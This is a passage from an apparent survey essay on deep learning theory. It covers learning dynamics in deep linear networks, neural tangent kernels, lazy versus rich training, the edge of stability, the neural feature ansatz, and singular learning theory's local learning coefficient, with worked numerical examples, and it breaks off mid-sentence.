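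where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). The equations also keep a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal stay equal. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow while u is small, speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. Integrating from a starting value u₀ gives the time at which the mode reaches half its strength:

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

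With u₀ = 0.001 and τ as the unit of time, a mode of strength 3 reaches half its final strength at about 1.33 and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 0.014. This wide separation comes from depth, because without a hidden layer the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and both modes would reach half strength at about 0.69.

The aligned starting weights are artificial, but Saxe and colleagues found that small random weights gave nearly the same curves. A network with a smooth nonlinear function, tanh, also behaved similarly on their task, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues list later work in which smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches or a penalty on large weights increased the bias toward a few strong modes.

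### Signal before noise

The order of learning helps generalisation if the strong modes carry the signal and the weak ones carry noise. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, calculated when this happens. Their training targets come from a linear rule with a few modes, plus random noise that has modes of its own. With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and their chosen noise level, the noise modes have strengths between about 0.29 and 1.71. A mode of the true rule must be stronger than about 0.84 to stand out from them. The noise slightly inflates the strength of the modes that do, so a true strength of 3 appears in the data as 3.25.

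Starting again from 0.001, this signal mode reaches half strength at 1.24 time units, and the strongest noise mode does so at 2.18. A network that stops training between those times has learned mostly signal. For a network with 50 hidden units, Lampinen and Ganguli's approximation for the best stopping time gives a test error of about 0.16, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If training runs to the end, their formula gives about 5.6, because the network has also learned 49 modes of noise.

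The best test error in this model depends on the task and hardly at all on the size of the network, provided the network is large enough to fit the data. Like the random-label experiment, this counts against bounds based on architecture alone. The model also explains Zhang and colleagues' finding that random labels take longer to fit. Randomising the labels spreads their variation over many weak modes, which the network learns slowly.

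However, this explanation applies only when training stops early. The small Inception network generalised even after fitting every image, so the order of learning cannot fully explain benign overfitting. Nonlinear networks in Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations also overfitted sooner than linear ones, probably because noise can attach to strong modes the network has already learned. Gradient descent is also not the best way to exploit the separation. Lampinen and Ganguli describe a direct method that shrinks each strong mode by the right amount and deletes the rest, and they prove that it does at least as well as gradient descent stopped at the best moment.

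### Linearising in the weights

A second simplification keeps the network nonlinear in its inputs but makes it linear in its weights. Near the initial weights θ₀, a network is approximately

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

A small gradient step on a training example x′ changes the output at another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name. K measures how much a correction at x′ changes the score at x. For the exclusive-or network f, which has nine adjustable numbers including the biases, K is 21 between (1, 1) and itself, and 3.8 between (1, 1) and (0.3, 0.3). A small step that lowers the score at (1, 1) by 0.21 therefore lowers the score at (0.3, 0.3) by about 0.038.

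In general, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their scaling of the weights, K stays constant during training and does not depend on the random initial weights when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. As the width grows, each hidden unit changes less during training, but there are more units, so the total change in the output does not shrink to zero.

When the kernel K is constant and the loss is squared error, training has an exact solution. The error splits into components along the eigenvectors of K, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). Unlike the rates in the deep linear network, these rates depend on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels. Two labellings of the same photographs therefore have the same fast and slow components, and a labelling is easy to learn if it consists mainly of fast ones.

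According to Simon and colleagues, the linearised theory accurately predicts average test error for arbitrary targets from the kernel and the structure of the inputs. Linearised models also reproduce double descent and the power laws by which test error falls with more data. Some evidence suggests that language models stay close to the linearised regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a new task.

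But the hidden representations barely change during training, so the theory does not capture feature learning and therefore often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. It also replaces a difficult optimisation problem with an easy one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise argues that theorems about this regime may explain why training converges without explaining how features form.

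### Lazy and rich training

A large output scale, like great width, can make a network behave linearly. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that this works for almost any model if the scale is large enough. They subtract the initial output and multiply the difference by a number α, which gives the predictor α[f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)]. They also divide the loss by α² to keep training at a comparable speed. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes an equivalent adjustment, dividing the learning rate by α², because the training steps would otherwise be too big when α is large.

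A network with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Its output is α(ab − 1)x, both weights start at 1, and the training target is x. To fit the target, ab must reach 1 + 1/α, and the network's kernel grows in proportion to a² + b².

| Output scale α | Final value of a and b | Final kernel, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.01 |

All three networks end up computing the same function. With α = 100, the weights hardly move and the kernel stays nearly constant, which is called lazy training. With α = 0.1, both change a lot, which is called rich training. Chizat and colleagues proved more generally that, over a fixed training time, the distance the weights move and the difference between the outputs of the network and its linearised copy both shrink in proportion to 1/α.

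Width affects training through the same scale. Dividing the output of a two-layer network by the square root of its width leads to the lazy limit, whereas dividing by the width makes the weights move further, so even an infinitely wide network learns features.

To find out which kind of training successful classifiers undergo, Chizat and colleagues trained a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 with α ranging from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell as α grew and then levelled off. They also widened the networks to try to make lazy training as accurate as possible, and compared the results with those of published methods that use fixed features. The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly.

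| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Hand-designed fixed features | – | 82.3 |
| Random fixed features | – | 84.2 |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 |

These results make it unlikely that lazy training explains the success of ordinary image classifiers. They are weaker evidence about generalisation, because the linearised networks failed to fit even the training images, doing no better on them than on the test images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some components of the error shrink extremely slowly. The gap in the table between learned features and the best fixed ones is about 7 percentage points, far less than the gap of 34 between the two ResNets.

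Chizat and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that distinguishes fitting from generalising. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to imitate another with three hidden units. With two-dimensional inputs, lazy and rich training both brought the training loss close to zero, but the hidden units turned towards the directions of the original network's three units only in rich training. With 100-dimensional inputs, test loss rose as larger initial weights made training lazier.

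### The edge of stability

The equations for modes and kernels assume infinitely small steps. Real steps are larger, and their size affects which solution training reaches. This effect depends on the sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss at the current weights.

For a single weight θ with loss ½λθ², where λ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so θ changes sign at each step but shrinks in size. A curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1, so θ still changes sign but grows. The boundary between shrinking and growing is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

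Training can succeed even at this boundary. Simon and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step. The sharpness rose steadily, a pattern known as progressive sharpening, until it reached about 2/η, the value at which training on a quadratic loss would diverge. It then hovered at or just above that value, in a regime called the edge of stability. The same thing happened at each learning rate they tried.

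A loss with two weights shows what prevents the blow-up:

Loss(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.02y.

Here y is the curvature in the x direction. The term −0.02y pushes y upwards and stands in for progressive sharpening. Once y passes 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude. But the slope of the loss in the y direction is ½x² − 0.02, so swings larger than 0.2 push y back down. The two effects balance when y equals 2/η and x flips between 0.2 and −0.2. Damian and colleagues developed a general account of this mechanism in 2022. In a real network, the third derivatives of the loss have the same effect as the product yx² here, turning oscillation into movement towards lower sharpness.

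The swings themselves are complicated, but their average effect is simpler. When only one direction is unstable, averaging over the swings gives, up to the choice of time unit,

dθ/dt = −∇Loss(θ) − ½σ² ∇S(θ),

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the mean squared size of the swings. The value of σ² follows from the condition that S stay at 2/η. Cohen and colleagues derive such time-averaged paths for several optimisers in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), and find that these paths accurately predict where the weights of real networks go over long periods of training.

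In the averaged equation, the learning rate sets a ceiling on sharpness, and training avoids sharp regions as though the loss included a penalty on them. A large learning rate is therefore an inductive bias. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation has limits. It takes so much computation that it is restricted to small networks and datasets, it becomes less accurate at very large learning rates, and it works better for squared error than for cross-entropy. It may also fail for ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly and which include many of the classifiers one would most like to explain.

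Progressive sharpening is less well understood than the ceiling. Theorists have proved that it occurs in deep linear networks. In the equations for a single mode of strength 3, for instance, the sharpness starts near 3, dips to 1.5 and ends at 6. Simon and colleagues know of no quantitative explanation that applies to realistic nonlinear networks. They also leave open how avoiding sharp regions affects the features a network learns, and why it sometimes improves generalisation.

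### The neural feature ansatz

The edge of stability is a regularity that experimenters found before theorists could explain it. Simon and colleagues collect several others, including neural collapse, the pattern that last-layer features form late in training. One of them concerns what the first layer learns to look at. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed it in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022):

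W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E_x[∇_x f(x) ∇_x f(x)ᵀ].

The feature matrix measures how strongly the first layer's weights respond to each direction in input space. The average gradient outer product measures how strongly the network's output depends on each direction, averaged over the data. The ansatz is that these two matrices are proportional after training. If it holds, the first layer amplifies each input direction to the extent that the output is sensitive to it.

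In the first exclusive-or network, f, all the first-layer weights point along (1, 1) and the output depends only on x1 + x2, so both matrices are multiples of the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). For the second, g, which depends only on x1 − x2, both are multiples of the table with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The matrices therefore distinguish f from g, although the four binary inputs cannot. The fact that each network's two matrices are proportional is not evidence for the ansatz. They had to be, because each network uses only one direction and the input gradient of any network is a combination of its first-layer weights. The ansatz is informative only for networks that use several directions, where it predicts their relative strengths.

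Radhakrishnan and colleagues report correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 between the two matrices in trained networks. The agreement was closer in settings where other researchers had argued that feature learning occurs, such as networks with finite width or initial weights near zero. The team also used the formula to let a kernel machine, whose features are normally fixed, learn features without backpropagation, the usual way of passing gradients through layers. This recursive feature machine alternates between fitting the data and reweighting the input directions by its own average gradient outer product. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the ansatz to convolutional networks by applying it to small patches of the image.

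Two matrices can be highly correlated without being proportional. Suppose the deep linear network has fully learned two modes of strengths 3 and 1. The feature matrix then weights the two input patterns in the ratio 3 to 1, because a² = u. The gradient outer product weights them 9 to 1, because it squares the output's sensitivity to each pattern. The ansatz therefore ranks the two patterns correctly but overstates the ratio between them by a factor of three, even though the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.98.

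Simon and colleagues describe the rule as heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate about the leading directions, and they cite only partial explanations. Weight decay accounts for some of the pattern. Suppose training ends at a point where the loss plus a penalty ½κ‖W₁‖² has zero gradient. Multiplying that condition by W₁ᵀ gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/κ) E_x[∇_x Loss · xᵀ].

This formula is exact, and it relates the feature matrix to gradients with respect to the input. But the ansatz uses gradients of the output, paired with each other, while the formula uses gradients of the loss, paired with inputs. Deriving the ansatz from the formula requires further assumptions about the data and the network.

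### Objections, and some solvable models from 2026

Linear networks and constant kernels are much simpler than the systems people use, and Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of large models will take a long time. They argue, however, that theories of small parts are already useful. Their best example comes from work on lazy and rich limits. If engineers scale a network's outputs and learning rates with its width as the rich limit requires, the best learning rate for a small network is also nearly the best for a large one, so they can tune the small network and reuse the setting. This shows that the theory describes something real about large networks, but knowing a good learning rate does not explain what a network has learned.

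The argument from simple models to real ones also rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid, and that making the network larger reduces the error. They acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, but they say that a general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained in any other way would refute it.

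Sceptics also point out that competent researchers have worked on such a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments now give quick feedback, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Others think that what is lacking is a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues reply that both theories are needed.

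They also concede that no unified theory covers networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and linearised networks only in their inputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) works towards a unified theory by describing ReLU networks in terms of linear modules whose training can be calculated. Three works from 2026 make different kinds of progress.

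Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace the separate nonlinearity in each hidden unit with a single operation that forms all products of the hidden values. When the target is a single simple polynomial term, the loss reduces to

½(1 − c·b·∏ᵢ aᵢ^(αᵢ))²,

where aᵢ is the weight on input i, αᵢ is the power to which that input appears, b is the output weight, and c depends on the nonlinearity and on how much the inputs vary. For a linear target this is the two-weight problem of Saxe and colleagues again. For the product of two inputs, a smooth relative of exclusive-or, it has three changing quantities instead of two.

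The simplified equations roughly predicted the loss curves of real two-layer networks on random Gaussian inputs. They also implied that, all else being equal, a network should need √2 times as many steps to learn a product of two different inputs as to learn the corresponding function of one squared input, and experiments confirmed this. On targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the loss fell in three steps at about the predicted times. Turnbull and colleagues call this agreement surprising because they did not derive their equations from the real network through rigorous approximations. The equations treat all hidden units alike, so they cannot describe how individual units specialise, as happens in networks trained on images or modular arithmetic, and their predictions are less accurate where specialisation matters more.

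Depth is the other difficulty. Nordio (2026), in *Learning Dynamics Reveal a Hierarchy of Weight-Induced Layerwise Gram Metrics*, a draft research note, rewrites the training of ReLU networks in terms of their activations instead of their weights. With one hidden layer and a fixed output layer, the errors r on M training examples obey

r(t+1) = r(t) − (2η/M) J(t) r(t).

Each entry of J is the similarity between two inputs multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are active on both. That fraction stays fixed in lazy training, which makes J a constant kernel, but changes in rich training, and the features change with it. Two hidden layers require a second set of variables to track signals passing backwards. From three layers on, Nordio needs a growing collection of further quantities that again depend on the weights. The description gets longer with every layer, which may explain why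 exact solutions have mostly been limited to shallow networks.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, handle any number of layers by giving up nonlinearity in the inputs and following a single gradient step. For a very wide network and n training examples with targets y, the similarities between examples at layer ℓ change from K to

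K + (η² d_ℓ / n²) K y yᵀ K,  with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6.

The added term makes examples with similar targets more alike. It grows quickly with depth, since d is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers.

Bhandarkar and Hanin then ask whether the new features predict better than the old ones. They fit the data with ridge regression, a linear fit that shrinks its predictions to limit the effect of noise. The new features give the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage and amplifies some noise. Even in a model simple enough to solve, then, feature learning helps only on suitable data, as does a preference for simple solutions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if their one strong direction has nothing to do with the target, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the new features never beat a well-tuned fit on the original ones. The new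 features do better when the strong direction is aligned with the target and the signal is large enough relative to the noise.

A last objection is that theorists have no agreed definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues accept and list among their open problems. Everyone agrees that feature learning must at least change the hidden activations for a given input. This criterion distinguishes rich training from lazy training, but it does not identify what the network has learned to detect. The definitions in use can also leave out what other researchers want to know. In a deep linear network, for example, one can rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The outputs, the similarities between examples and the feature matrix all stay the same, but every hidden unit now responds to a different mixture of patterns. None of these quantities can therefore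 show what a particular unit does.

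## The case that the geometry of the loss explains generalisation

The edge of stability keeps training away from the sharpest regions of the loss, but it does not explain why a less sharp solution should do better on new inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber offered a reason in 1997. They called a minimum flat if it lies in a large connected region of weights with roughly the same training error. A network in such a region still works after its weights are rounded, so fewer digits are enough to describe it. Flatness would then help for the same reason that a small file size does in Wilson's argument. By 2017 several groups had observed that minima that generalised well tended to be flatter.

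### The rescaling objection

But the flatness of a minimum can change without changing the network's outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with the same ReLU rescaling that can spoil PAC-Bayes bounds, which increases one layer's weights and shrinks the next layer's to match. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, can have output abx and loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly and compute the same function, but the largest curvature of the loss, a² + b², is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second.

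Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling defeats the usual definitions of flatness. Any minimum with some curvature can be rescaled into an equivalent one whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. Measuring the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum also fails, because rescaling can shrink a whole layer until a network with constant output lies within that distance. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly the same, makes every minimum infinitely flat because that region extends without limit along the rescalings.

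This is compatible with the observed correlation between flatness and generalisation, since ordinary training may never reach the artificially sharp copies. But it means that flatness cannot explain generalisation until someone specifies the coordinates in which to measure it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still finds good reasons to favour flat minima, but also reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalised perfectly.

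### Counting the weights that fit almost as well

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed with tools from algebraic geometry, measures something that rescaling cannot alter. Take a minimum w* and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights in the ball whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then

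V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted λ from Watanabe's coefficient for the whole space of weights. A lower λ means nearly optimal weights are more plentiful.

Two simple losses show the difference. For w1² + w2², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and m is 1. For w1²w2², every point on either axis is a minimum. Within the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a cross of area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ is ½ and the logarithm makes m equal to 2.

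| Tolerance ε | Area for w1² + w2² | Area for w1²w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time one halves an already small error. Each halving takes one extra bit for the first loss and about half a bit for the second.

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes near w* by a limited factor. This changes c but not λ, so the two-weight network has λ = ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Measuring volume only inside a small ball also removes the infinite volumes.

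If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2, so complexity depends only on the number of parameters. Networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their weights cancel out. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on λ. Take a network with one input, one output, no biases and H hidden units that use swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and suppose the correct output is always zero. When all weights are zero, λ is at most 1.13 for H = 4 and 5.2 for H = 100, while d/2 is 4 and 100. Complexity in this sense can therefore grow much more slowly than the number of parameters. λ also depends on the data, so unlike Rademacher complexity, it can differ between true and random labels.

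### Trading loss against complexity

The coefficient matters most directly to a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior over weights and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the training labels. With n examples and average cross-entropy L_n(w), the reweighting factor is exp(−nL_n(w)). The posterior probability of the region around w* is proportional to the integral of this factor times the prior. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral is roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n). Inserting the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives the local free energy,

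F = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms.

The posterior favours the region with the lowest F. If two solutions fit equally well, it favours the one with the lower coefficient.

Suppose solution B has a training loss 0.001 lower than solution A's but a coefficient higher by 40. With n training examples, B gains 0.001n from its better fit and incurs a penalty of 40 log n for its complexity. At 100,000 examples the gain is 100 and the penalty is 461, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours A. The gain and penalty are equal at about 527,000 examples, where the posterior switches to B. The switch is abrupt, because with 10% more data the odds in favour of B are already about e^49 to 1.

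Watanabe also proved that λ controls prediction error. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected excess loss of about λ/n (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). This is a much stronger link to generalisation than flatness has. But it does not mean that the posterior always favours the better predictor. If the formula held for A and B separately, B would predict better beyond 40,000 examples, where 40/n falls below 0.001, but the posterior would favour A until 527,000.

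### Estimating the coefficient

Exact coefficients are available for only a few families of models, including deep linear networks, so researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near a trained solution. Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights w* and take many small gradient steps on random batches. At each step they add random noise and a pull back towards w*. This approximately samples weights with probability proportional to

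exp(−nβL_n(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n,

where γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss over the samples. For 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of 46.

This works because steep and shallow directions count equally when the loss rises quadratically. The sampler moves far enough along each of these directions that nβ times the rise in loss averages ½, whatever the curvature. A direction where the loss rises with the fourth power of distance contributes ¼, and a perfectly flat one contributes nothing.

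The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, for which theoretical values are known. Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, though most of the networks reached almost zero training loss. The coefficient can therefore distinguish between solutions with nearly the same training loss. However, a higher learning rate also lowers the upper limit on sharpness, so the experiment does not show that the coefficient explains more than curvature does.

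### Stages of training and grokking

Researchers also track the estimate during training. Hoogland and colleagues did this for transformers, the type of network behind language models, and used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages. According to Kurumadani, many of these stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's computation and behaviour. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated a coefficient for individual components of a two-layer transformer. This let them follow how its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, took on different roles.

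Such measurements are problematic because the coefficient is defined only at a minimum, which a network in training has usually not reached. On the plateaus of a deep linear network, for example, the weights sit near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. The volume of weights with a loss below the current loss plus ε therefore does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine lists how to define the coefficient at such points as an open problem.

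In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later, and abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a move between two regions of low training loss. The network first reaches a region where it memorises, which has a higher coefficient, and later one where it generalises, which has a lower coefficient.

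They derive the learning coefficient λ for two-layer networks with squared hidden units that learn addition modulo a prime p. Each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, and one combined change to these weights rescales the unit without affecting the network's output. In the generic case, each distinct unit therefore adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ. For p = 53 this is 79, so a solution that needs ten distinct units has a coefficient of 790, and one that needs fifty has 3,950. In their experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation, even though they computed it from the training data alone. It also correlated with the severity of grokking under different training settings.

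This account ranks the two regions but does not predict when the network will move from one to the other. The switch between A and B happened because n grew, whereas a grokking network trains on the same data throughout. Cullen and colleagues therefore leave the timing to be explained by the training dynamics, and one candidate explanation is the change from lazy to rich training.

### Linking the data to internal structure

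A coefficient can show that a component has become more constrained, but not what the component does. Susceptibilities are meant to fill this gap. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, ask how the posterior around a trained network would shift if the training data contained slightly more of something, such as legal text. For a component C and a particular token (a word or part of one) in its context, the susceptibility is

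χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is over sampled weights. Here φ_C is the extra average loss from moving only C's weights, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. If the weight changes that raise φ_C hurt this token more than most, χ is negative. Adding more such tokens to the data would then hold C closer to its present weights.

Baker and colleagues tabulated these values by component and token for a transformer with 3 million weights. Patterns in the table separated induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence, from heads that handle common phrases. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead groups tokens by their susceptibilities and finds 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. Of these, 50.8% match features found by sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations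 of a few learned directions. The matches suggest both methods detect something real. The other clusters could be structure the autoencoders missed or a product of the clustering. They remain coherent when measured with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the method by calculating which change in the data should produce a desired change in the network. In one test, a transformer could classify strings of brackets perfectly by checking either that the brackets nest correctly or that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string ")(" distinguishes the two rules because it meets only the second. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise the coefficient of one solution more than the other, adjusted the training data accordingly and retrained. The share of networks that learned each rule shifted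 as predicted. They also sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads by changing the weight given to selected tokens.

These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation between coefficients and accuracy. But the most useful bracket strings were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a person might have chosen those without the theory.

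### The test at a billion parameters

Checking whether this geometry reflects what components do requires a mechanism identified by other means. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified such a mechanism in Pythia-1B, a language model with 144 components. Using interventions alone, they found 26 components that help the model close nested brackets. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training and compared it with each component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions changed when they set that component's output to zero.

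At the end of training, the components' estimated coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their causal effects. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. They also compared changes in each component's total curvature with changes in its causal effect from one checkpoint to the next. The median correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of components. However, the median was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own causal effect with the median across the model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend shared by the whole network.

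The study also casts doubt on earlier estimates at this scale. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. A pull towards the trained weights strong enough to prevent this obscured any information from the loss. Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples where the predictions barely changed. They also measured the loss at each checkpoint as the departure from the model's own predictions there, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and avoids the problem with saddle points.

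For a quadratic loss, the estimate has a simple form,

½ Σ_i sμ_i / (1 + sμ_i),

where the μ_i are curvatures and s combines the temperature and radius of the sampling. This is half the effective dimensionality that Wilson uses. At s = 10,000, the corrections beyond curvature came to a median of 0.032% of the estimate, so the higher-order structure that distinguishes singular learning theory hardly registered. Nor did the estimate settle on a single value. It kept growing roughly as s^0.6, because the curvatures tail off gradually without a gap between constrained and free directions.

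The formula also reintroduces the rescaling problem. For the two-weight network with s = 1, it gives 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), although the true coefficient is ½ at both. The difference disappears as s grows, but real measurements use a finite s. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) likewise notes that the local coefficient requires a choice of scale. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets the pull so that samples cover the current minimum but not its neighbours, which is sensible but leaves room for judgement.

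Ji and colleagues found more promising results at s = 1,000,000, where changes in the estimate had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own causal effect and only 0.13 with the model-wide median. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effects was 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which a count of constrained directions cannot detect.

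### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a posterior distribution, but training produces a single set of weights. Wang and Murfet state that the match between the two is a hypothesis. Its defenders point out that stochastic gradient descent, with its noisy steps, resembles the sampler used to estimate λ. Levine adds that Khan and Rue have derived stochastic gradient descent and other optimisers as approximations to a Bayesian update rule. The bracket experiment also supports the hypothesis, since calculations about the posterior predicted the effect of ordinary training. Comparisons between trained networks and random weights that happen to fit the data provide a further test.

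Despite the resemblance, training may stop before it reaches the region that holds most of the posterior probability. In grokking, for example, reaching that region can take very long, and a network whose training is stopped early may never get there.

### Does a low coefficient mean low test error?

For networks trained in the usual way, Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, write that the link between the local coefficient and generalisation has "so far been established empirically". They offer a partial remedy. They prove that the number of directions in which the true loss curves at a minimum is at most 2λ, and derive from this a bound on the true loss R in terms of the training loss R_S. For weights within a distance δ of a global minimum of the true loss, with high probability,

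R ≤ R_S + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where L, B and C are constants and η is an allowance for chance.

The bound does not grow with the number of weights, but it is far from usable. With L and B set to 1, a coefficient of 10 and 50,000 examples, the square-root term alone is 1.92, while the loss cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that training ends near a global minimum of the true loss, which is much of what a theory of generalisation needs to explain. It requires the loss to be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks, and experiments on those networks did not clearly support the result.

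The proof bounds the complexity by the number of curved directions, then replaces that number with the larger 2λ. Counting curved directions would therefore give a bound at least as tight. Muta and Imaizumi reply that this number is hard to determine in practice because many curvatures are close to zero, whereas one can estimate λ by sampling.

Their examples also revive a version of the objection from 2017. They compare three minima of a two-layer linear network with 26 weights, all of which compute the correct function. The three networks have exactly the same error on new inputs, but their coefficients λ are 7, 10.5 and 7. So λ is not a property of the function alone. This does not contradict the invariance of λ, because no smooth change of coordinates connects minima with different coefficients. A defender can answer that Watanabe's theorem concerns predictions averaged over a neighbourhood,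 and that minima computing the same function can have different neighbourhoods. That answer is fair for a Bayesian learner, but it does not help someone who deploys one trained network.

A low coefficient also does not guarantee that the network has learned the intended computation. Levine points out that the favoured solution could be a shortcut that works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. It is unsettled whether low coefficients even favour readable mechanisms. Researchers have found that some networks trained on modular addition use sines and cosines of particular frequencies, and Levine asks whether every exact solution with the lowest coefficient must have this form. The smallest case worth checking is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units.

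## Layers as a flow that separates the classes

The theories so far study a network's weights. Other theorists hold the weights fixed and follow the data as each layer moves it. Andreu, in *Opening the black box of Deep Learning*, introduces this idea with photographs of cats and dogs. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If the cat pictures form one set in that space and the dog pictures another, the layers must move the two sets until something simple, such as a flat boundary, divides them. We can therefore explain how the network decides by describing this movement.

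### From layers to a differential equation

The idea is easiest to make exact for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, writes a network of L such layers as

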